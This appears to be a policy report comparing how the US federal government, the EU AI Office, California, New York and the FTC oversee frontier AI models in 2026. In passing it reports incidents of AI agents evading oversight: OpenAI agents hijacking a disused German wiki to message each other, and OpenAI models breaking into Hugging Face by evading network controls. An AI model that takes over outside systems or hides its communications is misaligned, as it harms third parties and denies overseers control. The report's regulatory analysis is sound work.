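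The administration's answer is that, under the order, participation is voluntary and nobody needs a licence. It presents the action against Anthropic as a response to one company's conduct, under an export law that Congress had passed. This answer is formally stronger than its critics allow. Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of clause 3(c), but that clause limits only what section 3 authorises. The controls contradicted the order's wording less than they contradicted the impression it gave, which companies had reason to rely on.

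The action against Anthropic may also have been retaliation. The company had been in dispute with the Defense Department since February, when it sought limits on military uses of Claude, and the administration was fighting in court to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials wanted to hurt the company more than they feared the model. However, OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and also held back its model two weeks later, which suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation and that the episode is relevant to how the government treats other developers.

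OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as its government contracts or its own concern about hackers, and Altman's disappointment does not prove fear of an export letter. Still, a company does not usually call off a launch on the day because of a request it feels free to decline. The records that the government later listed in court, described below, also show that officials have cleared partners for early access to covered models. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for models that are good at hacking, although the known cases are delays of less than three weeks and no public evidence shows the government permanently refusing a model.

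Conner concedes in the Center for American Progress article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position while its own models were offline. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

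### What a developer cannot find out or contest

Developers of frontier models in the United States have much less guidance than companies applying to sell a new drug, which know roughly what evidence they need, how long the review should take and what they can do if they are refused.

The criteria are secret, and the need to protect the NSA's test questions does not justify this. There is good reason to classify the questions, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn what the government worries about. But the government could publish the standard without revealing the questions. OpenAI does this for its "Critical" level, publishing a definition that describes which abilities count. Without a published standard, a developer cannot prepare for the review, and nobody else can tell whether officials treat two similar models alike.

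The order limits how long the government may have access under the framework, but sets no deadline for a decision about release. On 12 June, Anthropic did not know how long its models would be offline. OpenAI's customers had no release date for GPT-5.6 until officials approved it. Deadlines matter to the companies because a frontier model may be the best on the market for only a few months. They would also protect safety reviews, since companies can press an agency with no fixed review period to cut a review short.

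Even supporters of the controls would have found a fuller explanation useful in the Anthropic case. The public explanation was largely a reference to national security and an anonymous official's complaint about recklessness. Other developers could not learn from it what kind of jailbreak makes a model too dangerous to sell abroad, or how good a fix has to be. The government could have explained both in a short public statement without describing the flaw.

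These decisions are hard to appeal. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an agency has violated the Constitution or gone beyond its powers altogether, but those cases are harder to win. It can generally also ask the head of BIS to reconsider, but here Kessler would have been reviewing a letter that his own superior had signed. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because officials had only made a request.

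A statute could supply these missing elements and still let officials act within hours in an emergency, by requiring them to give reasons and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The administration's method is faster than passing such a statute. But officials who can hold back a harmless model without explanation can also approve a dangerous one, and there is no published test that would reveal the mistake. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could also use this discretion for political or family advantage, by approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's, or by favouring a company in which his family had invested. Nothing suggests that either has happened, though it would be difficult to find out under the present arrangement.

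### Thirty withheld records

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month.

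Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses of executive power, had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. It sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's complaint that the executive is choosing which products companies may release, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides agreed on a narrower request that month. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

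The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, issued the refusal on 30 October. It found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. But the government had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

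These 28 messages run from 25 June, the day before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern those clearances. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so in at least some cases a developer sent the government its list and waited to hear which customers could have the model.

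The government's grounds for secrecy include national security, confidential business information and the confidentiality of advice to the president. These grounds are plausible for the customer lists but weaker for the framework, since a set of voluntary rules should contain at least some passages that could be public. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed.

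Conner asks in Lawfare whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because AISI lost its early access in September at the White House's request. Such a rule may interrupt access again with each covered model. If there is no such rule, officials made the September request outside their own framework, as they had with GPT-5.6.

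On 4 October, President Trump also announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the work will stay close to the security agencies, where secrecy is normal. The task force can coordinate what the NSA, Commerce and others do with models, but only Congress can give them new powers over developers, and the bills that would do so have not passed.

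## The European AI Office: a voluntary code backed by binding law

Unlike Britain or the US federal government, the European Union has a statute that requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces it. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand access to a model, order it off the European market and fine its developer. A code of practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, gives most of the detail on what they should do.

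### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

The rules for AI systems depend on what people use them for. The Act bans a few practices, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It classifies other uses, such as recruitment, policing and border control, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. When the European Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

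National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. Under *Article 79* (European Commission website), an authority that finds a dangerous system tells the company to correct it, and can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country if the company does not. This part of the Act is behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The EU has also postponed the main high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

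The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission alone enforces them through the AI Office. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, also gave the office exclusive responsibility from 27 July 2026 for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. A company such as OpenAI therefore answers to the office for both its models and the chatbots it builds on them. The amendments did not change the Commission's powers to stop or fine model developers.

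### Duties above the compute threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Commission can also designate a smaller model for the extra duties, taking into account factors such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. The provider of a larger model can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics make it safe enough to be exempt. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops, so updating an outdated threshold does not require a new act.

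A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the Commission should often hear of a model before it is finished. Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from the model's development;
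- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

The article does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is too much, or how many days a company may take to report an incident.

### How the code gets its legal force

The Code of Practice fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code still has legal consequences, for example in incident reporting.

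1. The Act obliges every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not it has signed anything.
2. The code turns this into a deadline, for example five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
3. A company that signs can show that it meets its legal duty by showing that it follows the code. The AI Office then mainly checks whether it does.
4. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of *Article 55*, and the Commission assesses them. It has to explain why its own deadline, perhaps ten days, is also quick enough.
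5. If either company falls short, the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act. When it sets the amount, it must take into account commitments that the company made under the code.

The Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking the code. A signer that ignores the five-day deadline can still argue that it reported without undue delay, but its case would be weak. It could also withdraw its signature, but it would still have a legal duty to report. That continuing duty is the main difference from the Seoul commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to rewrite its promise to pause by publishing a new policy. In Europe, any developer that rewrites its safety framework still has to convince the Commission that the new one is adequate.

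Signing the code does not fully protect a company. Under Article 55, only a European harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the code is a substitute until such a standard exists. The Commission offers signers "increased trust", according to its *General FAQ*.

The Act also has a more direct way to make a promise binding. Before ordering a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision (*Article 93*, also on the European Commission's website). Anthropic made a similar bargain with the US Commerce Department in June, while its models were offline, but no statute set out what the company could offer or what it would get in return.

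### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The two on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk, and its central requirement is a written safety framework, similar to the one in the Seoul commitments. The company must have the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and must send it to the AI Office. The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also specify when during training the company will run quicker, simpler tests.

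For each danger, the company defines risk tiers, normally as measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. The company explains which tiers are acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests miss something. It goes ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or, if necessary, hold the model back or withdraw it.

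The companies therefore still set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they did at Seoul, but they now have to defend those limits to an authority that can reject their reasoning. The chapter also expects signers to use at least the state of the art in most cases, so a company whose tests fall well behind its competitors' would find it hard to argue that they were appropriate.

Before releasing the model in the EU, the company sends the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to release it. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report or reply. In some cases it may send the full report up to 15 working days after release if it has provided an interim version. The company needs to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

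The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and publicly and found nobody qualified. The company chooses the evaluators itself, which may make them reluctant to offend it, but it must give them enough access and time to do the work properly.

Deadlines for the first report of an incident depend on the harm and run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

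| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines work well for events with visible damage but are less useful for a near miss, in which a model escapes its controls without hurting anyone.

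### Signers and refusers

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which covers most of the companies that make frontier models. Many of the others are small firms for which the safety chapter matters little in practice. Mistral's signature is notable because the company had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral now has to give the AI Office a framework if one of its models counts as a systemic risk, though the code does not require it to publish the whole document.

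Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. It still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

Meta refused to sign the code at all, PPC Land reported in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit. For instance, the code normally requires independent evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. But Meta can offer the Commission a different method instead, at the risk that the Commission finds it inadequate. That kind of uncertainty is probably greater for companies that have not signed the code than for signatories.

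The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The same duties apply to them if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, although the Commission would find it harder to inspect a company in Hangzhou or collect a fine from it.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, while models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office depended on developers' consent, like its British and American counterparts. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still discussing access to Claude Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied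 that the Commission would make sure it got this access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

The Commission can require documents from a provider. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that it can also interview staff during investigations. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, using its own staff or independent experts. It can also ask for the source code. The law firm Sorainen notes that the Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations on 20 July, including rules on access through programming interfaces.

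Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to reduce a risk. The article lets it request steps to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To require particular safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern". This requirement protects companies from orders based on a hunch, but it means the Commission needs good testers before it can use the power.

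The Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. None of these powers expressly lets the Commission stop a training run.

Fines are possible on four grounds: breaching the Act, failing to supply information or supplying misleading information, refusing a requested measure, and refusing access to a model. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the cap is

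0.03 × $60 billion = $1.8 billion.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. A start-up with a powerful model and hardly any sales can therefore still face a large fine. A company with $60 billion in sales could probably afford a $1.8 billion fine if a few months' lead over its rivals were worth more than that. For the largest developers, the threat of losing European customers may therefore be the stronger deterrent.

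A company can contest EU enforcement far more easily than Anthropic could contest the American export controls. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, then lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies' duties and much of the practice expected of them are also public, whereas the American threshold is classified.

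### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office planned to start with technical talks with companies and to use formal powers where those were not enough. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called such talks its "first tool of choice".

The AI Office used the mildest of those powers on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

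The public tone sharpened on 11 September, when Regnier told AI companies to get their models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of the code's deadlines clearly applied, since the agents stole nothing and nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI was late. Outside researchers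 discovered the takeover, and a duty to report does not help when a company has not noticed the incident.

Accounts also differ on how the Commission learned of the summer's incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Both accounts could be partly true if the companies told the Commission only shortly before they published. The conversations took place before the Commission could penalise companies for failing to report incidents.

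In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models really are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it had not announced any fine or recall. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, but at the current pace companies can release new models before it ends.

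### Models that never reach the market

The Act's duties for models depend on placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not customers pay. Limited access can be enough, so a release to a few trusted partners would count if one of them were in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times therefore described the break-in at Hugging Face as a murky case for enforcement.

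Yet some of the duties begin earlier. A developer has to notify the Commission of a model still in training. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land quotes, count a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", and Freshfields notes that providers must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle. One way to reconcile these provisions is to assume that releasing a model triggers duties that also cover the period before release. On this reading, a company that sells a model in the EU must be able to show that it managed the risks and guarded the weights from the beginning, but the duties don't apply if it never releases the model.

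The guidelines may also cover some internal versions, because they treat all of a company's later work on its model as part of that model's lifecycle. A company that trains a released model further for its own use could therefore still have duties for the internal version. This reasoning does not apply if the company starts a new pre-training run, because that creates a new model.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes a broader case in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). It argues that companies rarely use a model on its own internally. They build it into a system with tools and access permissions, and the Act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. According to the Act's preamble, a model inside such a system counts as being on the market.

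The AI Act's preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions for it. The process must not be essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk. Frontier models fail the third condition. This is the best evidence that the legislators did not want companies to avoid the rules by keeping their strongest models in-house.

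The argument is persuasive if staff at Google DeepMind or OpenAI use a frontier model in an EU office, but weaker if they use it in California. Apollo suggests that the Act might still apply if people in the EU use the model's output, but the provision it relies on covers AI systems, while the safety duties in Article 55 concern models. A preamble also cannot create a duty that the articles lack, though it can help a court interpret the law.

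A further exception covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law. That law treats scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale and separates it from product development. On this reading, an internal model that writes code for the next commercial model would not qualify. A model built only to study mathematics might qualify, however capable it was, because the exception does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

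The longer study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the question remains open. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but only the Court of Justice can settle it. Until then, EU law probably covers some internal use inside the EU and the training of models that later go on sale, but probably not a research model that never leaves an American company. The Commission can still ask about such a model if the company sells others in Europe, as it did in November. A company that refused to explain how it contains its research models would cast doubt on the security of the models it sells.

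### Too heavy or too thinly staffed

Meta and xAI find the rules too burdensome, European governments worry about competitiveness, and the Trump administration resents European fines on American technology companies. The Commission replies in its *General FAQ* that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model just over the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

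The reply is convincing for small firms, but it does not address the burden on the few companies the safety duties are meant for. Those companies can afford the paperwork. Delay would matter more to them, but the reported difference between the EU and Britain in delayed or withheld releases is only four percentage points. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This is plausible for hospitals and banks choosing a supplier, but hard to measure.

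The opposite criticism, that the AI Office is too weak to use its powers, is more serious. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. McNeil reported that the office as a whole was adding 38 people, but in late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 in the AI safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, even though it does not have to prosecute companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

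The Commission points to outside help in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models, which should help the office decide what to investigate. Panel members can warn the office about a dangerous model, but they are advisers, and the office still needs people who can spend weeks testing one.

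In November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups asked EU leaders for that capacity in an open letter, which Uuk summarises. Researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. The groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results. The Act already gives the AI Office the right to check them, but with about one evaluator for each company that received a letter in August, the Office can do so for only a few models at a time.

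## California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission: holding companies to their published promises

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and it can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law nationwide, can act against a company that misleads its customers about safety, although it has no AI statute.

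### What California requires

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), was the state's second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), the vetoed bill included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and bans on deployment. Newsom signed SB 53, which has none of these, in September 2025.

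*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines don't apply to them.

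A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

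When the company releases a model, even to a few partners, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It regularly sends summaries of the risks from internal deployment to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while training a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.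 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the protection.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, those amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

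### A standard that the company writes

SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for the companies' plans, a point that an analysis for the California Assembly made about an earlier draft. Each company writes its own standard, and the state can punish it for departing from that standard or making false statements about it.

Suppose a company's framework promises outside experts three weeks to test each new model. If the company gives them only two, the attorney general can sue, although no law requires three weeks or any outside testing. But before the tests start, the company can lawfully change the promised period to one week, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

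The first public dispute about compliance began within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at this level, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

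OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. The report it published with the model contained a clarification.

The clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a promise restrains a company very little if the company can wait until the day of a release to explain what the promise meant. Still, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had departed from its plan rather than interpreted it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate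 honestly about it".

Google's case depended on a similar question of wording. Its framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said that an updated version of its Deep Think system ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Model Republic suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the newer model.

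Companies have also begun to separate their voluntary promises from those they make under the law. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This lets a company put its ambitious promises in the document that is easier to abandon. The promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February was in its voluntary document. SB 53 still forbids a company from making misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in voluntary documents.

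### A break-in below the reporting threshold

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models did not trigger California's reporting rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the threshold.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm that has occurred from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. One could argue that the July incident qualified, but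 OpenAI could reply that evading network controls is not the same as deceiving the company. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In the late round of amendments that cut the fine, the legislature also narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

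In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the July break-in, but not a model that escaped without entering anyone else's systems.

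The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in without waiting for an amendment, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued in mid-November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). It also calls the company a public nuisance, an old legal term for someone who unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Claims of nuisance and deception don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so they can cover conduct during development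 that the newer law does not.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring the act closer to California's but also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* sets out the deadline and the penalties, which the amendments cut to a tenth of their original level.

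| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The new office is probably more important than the shorter deadline. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and it can add detail through rules without a new act. Depending on how far its rule-making power extends, New York could eventually require companies to put more in their frameworks than they would have chosen. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports and can't set such requirements. The 72-hour deadline also helps only if an incident qualifies for reporting, and New York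 has adopted some of California's key definitions.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* follows state bills up to June 2026 and finds that modest laws close to existing industry practice passed, while the strictest proposals failed.

### Federal attempts to override the states

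Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the Trump administration has tried to limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The president then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

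An executive order can't cancel a state law. The federal government has to convince a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or Congress has to pass a new statute that overrides, or pre-empts, it. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so there is little for California's SB 53 to conflict with.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but that nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Momentum may have shifted away from overriding state laws since the summer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI proposals then before Congress would override stronger state laws.

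SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. Pre-emption of laws about AI development would not necessarily protect companies from general consumer law, which applies to every kind of business.

### Consumer law without an AI statute

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone came to harm. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then skips the tests, the FTC may be able to act even though no statute required the tests.

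The agency has used this method for years to enforce privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it first obtains an order and can then seek large penalties if the company breaks it.

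News of an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic came on 30 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each demand was over 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a claim that reached customers, which the FTC can then compare with the internal records. Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

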